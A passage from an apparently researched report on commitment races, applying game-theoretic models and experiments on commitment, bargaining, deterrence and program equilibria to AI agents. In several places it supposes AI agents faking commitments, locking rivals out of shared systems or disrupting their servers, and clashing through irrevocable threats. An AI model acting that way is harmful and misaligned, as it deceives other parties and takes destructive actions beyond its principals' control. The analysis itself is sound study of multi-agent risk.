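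Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example. In one, the leader is likely to commit, provided the follower reads the leader's move correctly at least three quarters of the time. In another, the leader rarely commits, so the theory does not settle what players will do. Van Damme and Hurkens gave reasons for expecting the equilibrium that favours the leader. However, according to *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014), Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied lead to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

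*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) assumes instead that the leader knows something the follower does not. In the output market with a free choice of output, a leader with no costs would commit to 60 units and one that pays 10 a unit would commit to 50. A follower that doesn't know the leader's costs can't deduce its output in advance, so even an imperfect observation of it is informative. Maggi found that when errors are small, the outcome is usually close to the one with perfect observation. AI agents will often be unsure of one another's goals and costs, so Maggi's model probably describes them better than Bagwell's.

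Bagwell's result also requires that either reading can follow either output. Suppose the instrument sometimes misses an output of 60 but never shows 60 when the leader has made 40. A reading of 60 then proves that the leader made 60, and a follower that sees it makes 30. Both making 40 is no longer an equilibrium, and with a 1% error rate the leader again makes 60 about 99% of the time. So a commitment that rivals occasionally overlook can be worth nearly as much as one they always see, provided nobody can fake it. A deposit on a public register is closer to this kind of commitment than an agent's own account of its intentions.

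### Testing Bagwell's result on students

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the result in Berlin using a game with the same structure. Leaders earned 4.80 marks if they took the lead and the follower gave way, and 3.20 if both made the choices they would make when moving at the same time. Each leader put a written choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to choose before opening the envelope, and nobody played the same opponent twice.

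| Chance of a wrong reading | Rounds | Leader leads, follower gives way | Both play as if moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% |

A 1% error rate did not harm leaders. With a 10% error rate they began cautiously, and only 7 of 20 took the lead in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In the longer session, the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Bagwell's prediction therefore held to some extent for beginners facing a noticeable error rate, but not for experienced players.

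Followers mostly believed what they read. Of the 212 times they read that the leader had taken the lead, they refused to give way only 16 times. Huck and Müller thought experienced players might have reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but simple trust fits the data at least as well. In that equilibrium, followers who read that the leader held back should still give way almost half the time. When 1% of readings were wrong, only 4 of 18 did, though 18 cases are too few to settle this. If AI agents are as trusting, seeing one another's moves imperfectly will not stop them from racing to commit, and they will also have a reason to fake commitments.

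### When looking costs something

A follower may have to pay to see what the leader did. In the two-by-two market, a follower that guesses wrong loses 100, so looking at the leader's output is worth 100 times the probability of a wrong guess. If looking costs 1, a follower that is more than 99% sure of the leader's output won't look. The leader then can't influence the follower, so it chooses the output it would have chosen if both had moved at the same time.

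Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that if observing the leader's move costs the follower anything, the leader loses its advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, John Morgan and Várdy extended this result to many standard models of competition on output and price, including some in which firms commit by investing. They also found that the advantage returns if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied a contest in which the follower can buy a more or less precise view of the leader's move, and found a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of committing.

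Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude from these results that a leader can gain from committing if the follower can't avoid seeing the commitment, or if seeing it helps the follower choose. They argue that the second condition nearly always holds in practice, because people are rarely certain what someone else has done. In earlier laboratory experiments, which they cite, Morgan and Várdy found that commitment kept its value when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

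An AI agent might check a rival's commitment by auditing a program or finding out who controls a deposit. If the rival has a long record of bluffing, other agents may stop checking, and then even a real commitment would have no effect.

### Refusing to look

A follower can also protect itself by refusing to observe the leader's move. Schelling's party who could not be reached by mail had this protection. The follower in the output market would benefit from it too, because a leader that knows the follower won't see its output has no reason to produce 60.

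Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people discover this. They had 254 people in Copenhagen play a bargaining game over 100 points for 15 periods. Player A makes a demand, and then player B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. In theory, a B who sees A's demand will demand whatever is left, so A demands at least 99. But in one version, B could choose not to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand.

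At first, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look, but by the end more than 85% refused. They seem to have learned this from their own earnings. In a second version, where A did not find out what B had decided, only 18% refused on average. The table gives average points.

| B's decision | Does A know it? | A's demand | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to look | Yes | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
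| Looks | Yes | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Refuses to look | No | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Looks | No | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

When A knew that B would not look, B earned about 15 points more and A lost nothing, because the players avoided disagreement. In a version where B always saw the demand, about a third of B players facing a demand of 70 asked for more than the remaining 30, which left both players with nothing. When B visibly refused to look, nearly nine in ten players on each side asked for exactly half.

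B did worst when it refused to look at A's demand and A didn't know it had refused. A still demanded about 60, B asked for about half without knowing this, and the two demands usually clashed. Refusing to look is therefore itself a commitment, and it works only if the other side learns of it in time. Its success here also depended on there being an obvious fair division. Two agents negotiating over several issues, each with its own idea of what is fair, could refuse to look and still make incompatible demands.

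### Could superintelligent agents solve the problem this way?

In the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, the main defence is for each agent to refuse to simulate its rival until it has committed itself. The post acknowledges that two agents doing this may together claim more than there is to share, and proposes penalties that grow with the overlap so that a small mistake leads to only a small loss.

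In the post's example, two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is much better than in the Copenhagen bargaining game, where two demands of 51 would have left both players with nothing.

The penalties become severe when the combined claims go well over 100%. If both sides claim *d* percent under the same rule, with *d* above 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. Two claims of 55% leave each side with 35%, and two claims of 60% leave each with 20%. If one side claims 70% because it contributed more and the other claims half, they get 30% and 10% and destroy the other 60%. The post predicts that superintelligent agents will anticipate each other's claims well enough to avoid this. But an agent that has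 deliberately avoided simulating its rival has given up some of the information it would need to anticipate the rival's claim.

The writer soon lowered the estimated chance that the solution works, to 75% in a note from 13 April 2025, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. Two copies of one model could hardly avoid this, since each can predict the other by looking at its own plans.

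Three days later the writer added the more serious objection described earlier, that an agent may want to yield to ultimatums issued blindly. The Copenhagen results show why yielding is tempting. When A did not know about the refusal, B players who refused to look earned 21.4 points, while those who looked earned 33.7.

The writer now claims only that the proposal keeps a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. Graded penalties could do that whether or not the agents refuse to look. But the claim that agents face no time pressure has lost its main support, because a rival can still gain by committing before it hears of an agent's policy.

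### Commitments that harden over time

The commitments discussed so far have been either final or empty, but many real ones become harder to reverse over time. A firm preparing to enter a market can cancel a lease cheaply in the first month, but only at great expense after it has hired staff and bought machines. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models this by letting each player announce an action and change it as often as it likes before a deadline. Each change costs money, and the cost rises until changing is no longer worthwhile.

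One of their examples is an incumbent facing a possible entrant. The incumbent's payoff comes first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The deadline is at time 20, and a change at time *t* costs *t*. An entrant facing a fight would gain 10 by withdrawing, so it can credibly withdraw until time 10. The incumbent would gain 5 by switching to a fight that drives the entrant out, so it can credibly switch until time 5. If the entrant still planned to enter just before time 5, the incumbent would therefore switch, and the entrant would withdraw. The entrant foresees this and plans from the start to stay out, so the incumbent earns 12 without having to fight.

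Neither firm could get this result by making a single binding move first. If the incumbent had to commit first, it would fight and earn 10. If the entrant committed first, it would enter, and the incumbent would earn 5. In Caruana and Einav's model, the incumbent gains from being able to commit later, while the entrant can still respond.

Their main result is that the order and timing of moves make no difference in games with two players and two actions, as long as both players can revise their plans often enough. The payoffs and the costs of changing course determine which player prevails. They argue that this describes the contest between Boeing and Airbus over very large passenger jets. Both companies invested in the idea, but Boeing had more reason to back off because such a jet would have competed most directly with its own 747. Airbus went on to launch the A380.

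In Chicken, suppose changing course at time *t* reduces driver A's payoff by 2*t* and driver B's by only *t*. Swerving to avoid a crash is worth 9, so it stops being worthwhile for A after time 4.5 and for B after time 9. B will have to be the one to swerve, so it plans to do so from the start, and neither driver gains by announcing first. If the drivers' payoffs and penalties for changing course are identical, as they could be for two copies of the same AI agent, the timing matters again, because the driver with the last worthwhile chance to swerve has to take it.

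Under these conditions, agents have little reason to race for fear of coming second. But the result does not hold for all games with more than two players, and it requires a known deadline and commitments that gradually become harder to reverse. The model does not cover an agent that can make an irrevocable commitment at the start, or one whose operator can reverse its commitment with little penalty up to the last moment. A rule that made binding commitments take effect in stages, for instance through a deposit that grows each day, would bring AI agents closer to the model's conditions and give their rivals time to respond.

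Gradual commitment can still be wasteful. *Production targets* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) applies the same idea to two firms that plan their output in advance and pay to change their plans. Each firm raises its target early to avoid becoming the follower, then cuts it as production approaches, but not all the way back. With the costs in the paper's main example, two firms in the output market would each make about 44 units instead of 40 and earn roughly 1,400 instead of 1,600, before paying for the changes of plan.

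Caruana and Einav found a similar pattern in the monthly production targets of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1965 to 1995. Six months before production, targets were about 5% above actual output. The gap grew to 10% two or three months before production and then shrank. General optimism could also explain why targets were too high, but it less easily explains why the gap first grew. Caruana and Einav acknowledge that the pattern varied considerably from month to month, and that the companies may also have used their targets to share information about demand.

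### Does transparency ease a race or feed it?

Clifton asked in 2020 when mutual transparency would make a commitment race less dangerous and when it would make the race more dangerous. A country that watches another closely can probably detect a doomsday device while it is still being built. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

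A variation on Chicken shows how these effects can combine. Each driver decides whether to try to throw out the wheel, and if both try, one is slightly faster. The slower driver may notice in time, in which case it keeps its wheel and swerves. If it doesn't notice, they crash. A driver that never meant to throw out its wheel swerves. With the earlier payoffs, the equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike gives these results:

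| Chance that the slower driver notices in time | Chance that each driver tries to commit | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 5% | −0.5 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | −1 |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Better visibility makes it safer to try to commit, so drivers try more often. Until visibility reaches 90%, the extra attempts more than cancel the benefit, and crashes become more common. Above 90%, both drivers always try, so further improvements make crashes less common. Visibility has to exceed 99% before the drivers are better off than they would be with no visibility.

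These figures depend on how bad a crash is, and they cover only finished commitments. Monitoring can also reveal preparations while someone may still be able to stop them. An operator or regulator that sees an agent building a doomsday device can order it to stop. A rival without that power may rush to finish its own device first.

Clifton also asks whether developers would have to plan for transparency early so that AI systems can later inspect one another. If the drivers in the Chicken example went slowly from not seeing each other at all to seeing each other perfectly, they would pass through the most dangerous range of visibility on the way.

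## When commitments clash and when they deter

Fighting brings losses to both sides, so two rational sides should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100, each would win a fight half the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 30 from a fight, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. Powell writes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that research on war has mostly attributed bargaining failures to problems of information and problems of commitment. The usual commitment problem is that neither side can bind itself to honour a settlement. Clashing commitments create the opposite problem, because each side has bound itself too firmly to a position the other cannot accept.

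### Chicken with a costlier crash

Take the earlier payoffs in Chicken (1 for driving on alone, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve), but let a crash cost each driver *L*, which is more than 1, instead of 10. If the other driver drives on with probability *p*, swerving earns −*p* on average and driving on earns

(1 − *p*) − *pL*.

The two are equal when *p* = 1/*L*. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each therefore drives on with probability 1/*L*, and they crash with probability 1/*L*².

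| Cost of a crash | Chance that each drives on | Chance of a crash | Each driver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

When a crash becomes ten times as harmful, it happens one hundredth as often, so the average loss falls to a tenth. This holds even if each driver has already decided whether to drive on, rather than choosing at random, as long as the other knows only how often drivers of that kind drive on.

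This reasoning implies that AI agents would lose less to conflict if conflict were more destructive, but it assumes that both drivers know how much they would lose in a crash and correctly estimate how often the other drives on. Suppose each driver would lose 100 in a crash but expects to lose only 10. They each drive on 10% of the time, crash 1% of the time and lose 1 on average, a hundred times what they would lose if they knew the true figure.

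Misjudging the other driver can be worse. When a crash costs 10, a driver who thinks the other will drive on 9% of the time does best by always driving on. If both make this small mistake, both always drive on and are certain to crash.

The benefit of making crashes more harmful also disappears if a few drivers are overconfident. Suppose one driver in twenty is sure that the other will swerve, and so drives on however harmful a crash would be. If the loss from a crash is 10, the remaining drivers can offset this by driving on less often, and the overall rate of driving on stays at 10%. If the loss is more than 20, they always swerve, but the overall rate cannot fall below 5%. The chance of a crash then stays at one in 400, so the average loss rises with the harm a crash does, from 0.05 when the loss from a crash is 20 to 0.25 when it is 100 and 2.5 when it is 1,000. So if some AI agents are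 overconfident however much is at stake, making conflict more destructive eventually increases the average loss.

### Commitments that may fail

A driver who has thrown out the steering wheel knows the car cannot swerve. Negotiators are often less sure whether they could back down. A union leader who has publicly demanded a 10% raise may lose the job by accepting 5%, or find that the members don't mind. Schelling made a similar point about governments, whose decisions in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present and which studies are finished.

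*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this uncertainty formally. In the model, as *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes it, two parties make their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick to their demands, they reach no agreement.

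Crawford showed that rational parties can fail to agree. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's finding that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement, although one might expect disagreement mainly when a high cost is likely.

In a simplified example, two agents divide 100 points. Each makes a demand and then has probability *q* of being stuck with it. Otherwise, it can back down without penalty. An agent that can back down gives way to one that is stuck, even if that leaves it almost nothing. If both can back down, they split the points equally. If both are stuck and their demands are incompatible, they get nothing.

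Suppose both plan to ask for 50, and one considers asking for everything instead. It would earn

(1 − *q*) × (50 + 100*q*)

on average. If *q* is 10%, that comes to 54, so asking for everything is better than settling for 50. The other agent will usually be free to give way, and the two will rarely be stuck together. If *q* is 90%, asking for everything earns only 14, so both may stick to 50. Whenever *q* is below one half, at least one agent gains by abandoning any compatible pair of demands, and some risk of disagreement is unavoidable.

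Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found that this risk remains when commitments are likely to hold, if merely attempting to commit carries a small penalty. An agent that expects to get half anyway can avoid the penalty by not trying to commit. But its rival then has a reason to commit to taking everything. The table shows average points, with A's first, when attempts succeed 90% of the time. It leaves out the small penalty.

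| | B tries to commit to everything | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit to everything | 9.5, 9.5 | 95, 5 |
| A waits | 5, 95 | 50, 50 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. When both try, both succeed 81% of the time, and then neither gets anything. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, once the parties rule out plans that cannot be worthwhile, the only outcome left is conflict with probability *q*². *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* says their result shows that incompatible attempts may be unavoidable when the parties can commit only before negotiations begin and their attempts may fail.

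A perfectly reliable commitment can be less dangerous than one that sometimes fails. If A is certain to succeed in committing to demand the whole prize, B gets nothing whether or not it tries to commit too, so it saves the cost of trying and gives way. If A's attempt fails one time in ten, B has a reason to try, because it could then take everything when A fails. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that perfect commitments allow two outcomes in which one side takes the whole prize, and a third with a high probability of conflict.

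An AI agent whose operator sometimes overrides it has the kind of imperfect commitment that causes this trouble. If overrides are rare and neither agent can foresee them, each may commit in the hope that the other's operator will step in. But in the example, an agent gains only 4.5 points by trying to commit when its rival is also trying, so one of them would wait if the cost were slightly larger. The example also assumes that an uncommitted agent will settle for almost nothing, which people often refuse to do.

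The risk of disagreement largely disappears when both sides know how much each would lose by backing down. In Dutta's 2012 model, an agent loses more the more it concedes. Suppose each agent loses one point for every point it concedes, and A demands 80 of the 100 points. B can demand 50 instead of the remaining 20. A's demand leaves B so little that B would then lose overall by giving way, since it would receive 20 points and lose 30, so B holds firm. A would receive 50 and lose 30, so A gives way and is left with 20. In equilibrium the two demands add up to 100, and neither agent gets more than two thirds of the points.

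Commitments may also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators whose commitments expire at random and who can then make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, in which agreement comes late and the delay leaves the sides worse off.

Larger groups face a further problem if every member has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiators who declare a minimum they will accept, knowing that the declaration may not bind them. Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes some of what it could share, while every equilibrium under any majority rule avoids this waste. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who asks for too much, which makes a tough commitment less attractive. A group of AI agents that needs everyone's consent would lack this protection.

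People in a recent experiment handled the problem much better than these models suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and the other set the least they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share, without seeing the other's choice. The proposer could safely wait and offer whatever the responder had committed to, so Chlaß and Miettinen expected only the responder to commit, and to demand 10 euros. Instead, both players typically committed to about half, and in the late rounds these pairs wasted almost none of the money, while pairs who could not commit still wasted a significant amount.

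These players had an obvious division to aim for, and their commitments never failed. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would do when each hopes the other's commitment will fail.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Agents may disagree about what is fair even if neither wants to exploit the other, which is how the two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* came to punish each other. Kokotajlo suggests that one might judge fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, two standards economists use for dividing gains. These solutions often recommend similar but not identical divisions.

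Suppose two agents divide one unit of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values its share, *x*, at *x*. The second receives 1 − *x* and values it at √(1 − *x*), so even a small share is worth a lot to it, and each further increase adds less value.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, *x* × √(1 − *x*). The product is largest when *x* = 2/3, so the first agent gets 0.667 and the second 0.333.

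The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Each agent values the whole unit at 1, so the solution requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* = 1. The first agent then gets 0.618 of the unit and the second gets 0.382.

If the first agent insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they claim 0.667 + 0.382 = 1.049 units in total, so they are fighting over about 5% of the prize. If the fight destroys the whole prize, each agent loses more than twelve times as much, by its own valuation, as it would have lost by accepting the other's standard.

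If each agent had adopted the other's standard, their claims would have totalled 0.951 and they would not have clashed. The clash depends on each agent holding the standard that favours it. This could happen by chance, but it is more likely if agents already know roughly what they will want when they choose a standard.

Careful reasoning might not lead two agents to the same standard either, because respectable models of bargaining can support different divisions as fair. In Dutta's 2012 model, as the penalty for backing down becomes extremely large, only one division is an equilibrium. It matches a solution that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. John Nash's 1953 analysis of a closely related game led to a different solution.

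Agents that share a standard can still clash if they disagree about the facts. Suppose both accept the Nash solution, but the second convinces itself, or pretends, that it values the resource the same way the first does. The solution would then be an equal split, so the second agent insists on 0.5. The first still insists on 0.667, and together they claim 1.167 units.

### Defending what one holds

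Two commitments can coexist if each agent only promises to defend what it already has. Suppose one agent controls 60 of 100 servers and another controls the remaining 40. If each commits to retaliate when the other seizes any of its servers, the commitments cover exactly 100 servers, and both agents can keep their commitments forever. If each instead commits to disrupt the other until it controls 60 servers itself, they are claiming a total of 120. At least one must break its commitment, or they will keep disrupting each other.

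Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* divides threats into deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, which aims to make an adversary act. An army can deter an enemy from advancing by burning the bridges behind itself and waiting. To force the enemy to retreat, the army has to commit itself to advancing, for instance by setting fire to the grass behind itself when the wind is blowing toward the enemy.

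A deterrent threat can be open-ended because it applies whenever the other side crosses the line. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. "Stop where you are" is also a clearer instruction than "go back", which doesn't specify how far.

Both kinds of threat also need a believable assurance that whoever complies will be safe. If someone expects to be shot whether they stop or not, the threat gives them no reason to stop. Under a deterrent threat, the target sees this assurance confirmed each day that it doesn't cross the line and nobody shoots. Under a compellent threat, the target has to give something up before it learns whether more demands will follow.

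A successful deterrent threat never has to be carried out, so it can be far more severe than the offence. A compellent threat often has to begin hurting before the other side gives in, and it may hurt both sides, so it must be something the threatener can bear. Schelling suggested limiting the pain by creating a small risk of disaster that lasts until the other side complies. A 1% risk each week might be tolerable for a week or two, but after ten weeks the chance that disaster has struck is almost 10%. The total risk keeps growing while each side waits for the other to give in.

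The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began with a failure of deterrence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, but Schelling thought some part of the warning was unclear or not credible. Once the missiles had arrived, the Soviets could wait, and President Kennedy had to take the next step to get them removed.

Clear boundaries make deterrence more reliable. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in the water. If nobody objects, the child stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems serious enough to punish. A rival can test a vague commitment in the same way, until it either gains what the commitment was meant to protect or goes too far and triggers retaliation. AI agents could set precise boundaries for things that a computer system records, such as who controls a server,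 but would find this harder for customers or political influence.

Defensive commitments can still clash if the two sides disagree about who holds what. Two agents might claim the same server, one because it controlled the server last month and the other because it controls the server now. Each would believe it was deterring the other. New resources cause a similar problem. Nobody holds them yet, so a commitment to defend a future share is in effect a demand. If AI agents mostly compete over things that did not exist a year earlier, existing holdings will settle few of their disputes.

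### The fear of a surprise attack

Two sides that only want to keep what they have may still fight if each fears that the other will strike first. Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

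Schelling's model gives each side 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks an unprepared rival gets *h*, which is less than 1, and the victim gets −*h*. Suppose each side knows that there is a probability *P* that the other will attack even though it has no good reason to, perhaps by accident. Attacking then earns (1 − *P*) × *h* on average, while waiting earns

(1 − *P*) − *P* × *h*.

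Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50% chance of an unprovoked attack, but if *h* is 0.9, the limit is 10%. Neither side would start a fight for its own sake in either case, since peace is worth 1, but with the larger advantage, a much smaller suspicion is enough to make attacking first the better choice.

In this version of the model, the outcome changes suddenly at the limit, whereas Schelling expected each side's fear to increase the other's step by step. When the limit is 10% and both sides know that the risk is 9%, neither has a reason to attack and each knows this about the other, so worrying about the other's worries doesn't raise the risk above 9%. If the risk is 11% instead, both attack at once.

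Each side's fear increases the other's when fear makes mistakes more likely. A nervous householder facing a burglar is more likely to fire by accident, which makes the burglar more nervous too. Schelling showed that a calm and rational government can behave in a similar way because its warning system is imperfect. To miss fewer real attacks, the government has to act on weaker evidence, so it responds to more false alarms.

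Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Starting from 2%, the chance rises to 3%, then 3.5%, and levels off at 4%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, the chance rises toward 20%. With *h* at 0.9, it passes the 10% limit on the way, and each side would then do better to attack deliberately.

A greater advantage to striking first therefore adds to the danger by lowering the risk that either side can tolerate and by making a missed warning more harmful, which gives both sides a reason to act on weaker evidence. Schelling concluded that the balance between two armed sides is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. He also showed that a side may benefit from making itself less able to launch a surprise attack, or from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

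Among AI agents, a first strike might mean locking a rival out of a shared system before it can react. The advantage would be large if the rival had no other access and small if it kept a working copy elsewhere. Agents that respond to warnings automatically could go through several rounds of growing suspicion before a person checked whether the first warning was real.

Committing first can also be a kind of surprise attack. In the earlier output market, though, coming second hurt a firm much less than a successful surprise attack hurts its victim, because the firm could still give way and earn 900. An agent that expects a tolerable outcome from coming second has less reason to act on a weak suspicion.

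## Conditional commitments as a way out of the race

Most of the commitments described so far are fixed. A firm makes 60 units, or a driver throws out the steering wheel, whatever the rival has done. A commitment can also depend on the rival's commitments, as when a country binds itself to disarm if its neighbour has bound itself to do the same. Two agents that can make such commitments can sometimes reach an agreement without either having to commit first.

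### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers two computer users who each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Suppose each gets 2 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that user gets 0 and the other gets 3. In this game, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each user gets 1 more by withholding than by sharing, whatever the other does, so both withhold and get 1 each.

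Now suppose that each user instead submits a program to a shared computer, which runs both programs to determine what each user does. Each program can read the other's code, so a user can submit a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise withholds. If both users submit this program, both share and get 2. If one user submits a different program, the other user's program withholds, and the user who switched gets at most 1. Neither user gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

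A plain promise to share if the other user shares can be circular, because each decision depends on the other. Tennenholtz's program avoids this by comparing the two programs' texts, which exist before any decision is made. But an extra space in one copy would make both programs withhold. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers such an equilibrium too fragile to be likely in practice.

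Later programs can cooperate even if their texts differ. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations continues until one simulated program cooperates outright, and both programs then copy that cooperation. Without the small probability, they would simulate each other forever.

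### Too many stable agreements

Conditional programs can also sustain much worse arrangements. Tennenholtz proved that they can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs carry out the arrangement when they match, and punish any player that submits a different program.

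In Chicken, a program can punish the other driver by driving on, which leaves that driver with −1 at best. Any arrangement that gives each driver more than −1 on average can therefore be stable. For example, both drivers can swerve and get 0. They can also each drive on 30% of the time, in which case they crash 9% of the time and each lose 0.9 on average, nine times what they lose in the ordinary equilibrium with random choices and no commitment. Even then, neither driver would submit a different program, because the other program would respond by driving on and the driver who switched would lose at least 1.

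*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) reached a similar conclusion for two-player games, using a general model of conditional commitments. The commitments are voluntary, in that either player can still play the original game without committing. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, who can agree to reveal what they know if others do too.

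These results show that conditional commitments can support a good agreement, but the agents still have to choose among many such agreements. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) proved that a well-designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning that no one can do better without making someone else worse off. But when two agents divide 100 points, splits of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 are both efficient.

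Agents may also fail to reach any of these equilibria. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. The payoffs are:

| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
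| First picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant could submit a flexible program that gives way if the other program is completely rigid and otherwise insists on its own favourite slot. But if each expects the other to submit the flexible program, each does best to submit a rigid one. One program then picks slot 1 and the other picks slot 2, so the meeting never happens. The assistants clash even though both could have submitted conditional programs, because each misjudged what the other would submit.

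### When contracts arrive in order

In Tennenholtz's model, both players submit their programs at once. Smart contracts, the self-executing contracts described earlier, usually run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, where one contract can arrive before another. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a device that removes some of its owner's later moves. If only one player can deploy a contract, that player becomes an ordinary leader, like the firm that fixes its output at 60. If both can, the first contract can depend on the second one's terms, which gives the first contract's owner more power than an ordinary leader.

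In the output market, an ordinary leader earns 1,800, but a conditional commitment can earn it nearly twice that. Suppose the leader's contract commits it to make 59.5 units if the follower has bound itself to make just 1, and 120 units otherwise. If the follower refuses, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. If it complies, the price is 59.50, so the follower earns 59.50 and the leader earns about 3,540. The leader gets this profit by threatening to drive the price to zero, which it would never do if it were free to choose its output.

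Deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy one that commits it to nothing. This changes the earlier conclusion about markets in which it pays to follow, such as the price market, where a firm that committed to a fixed price earned 32.14 and its follower earned 33.15. With conditional contracts, the first firm can commit to giving its best response to whatever price the second commits to, and so earn at least the follower's profit. Conditional commitments can therefore start a race in a market where no firm would have hurried to commit to a fixed price.

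*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the same advantage with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then provoke the attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain without a deterrent. If the prime minister could commit first, he or she could promise in the letter not to retaliate if the enemy promised the same in its orders, and threaten a preemptive attack otherwise.

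### The first vendor takes everything

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, apply the idea to people who trade currencies on a blockchain. Blocks of transactions join the blockchain one at a time, and the miner who assembles each block can refuse trades that don't pay enough. A trader who refuses to pay one miner has to wait for the next. Landis and Schwartzbach compare the miners to popsicle vendors along a one-way boardwalk.

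Suppose a popsicle is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the vendors nothing to make, and each step along the boardwalk reduces what the buyer gets from a purchase by 10%. Without commitments, the first vendor can charge at most 0.10, because the buyer could get 0.90 by walking on to a second vendor who charges nothing.

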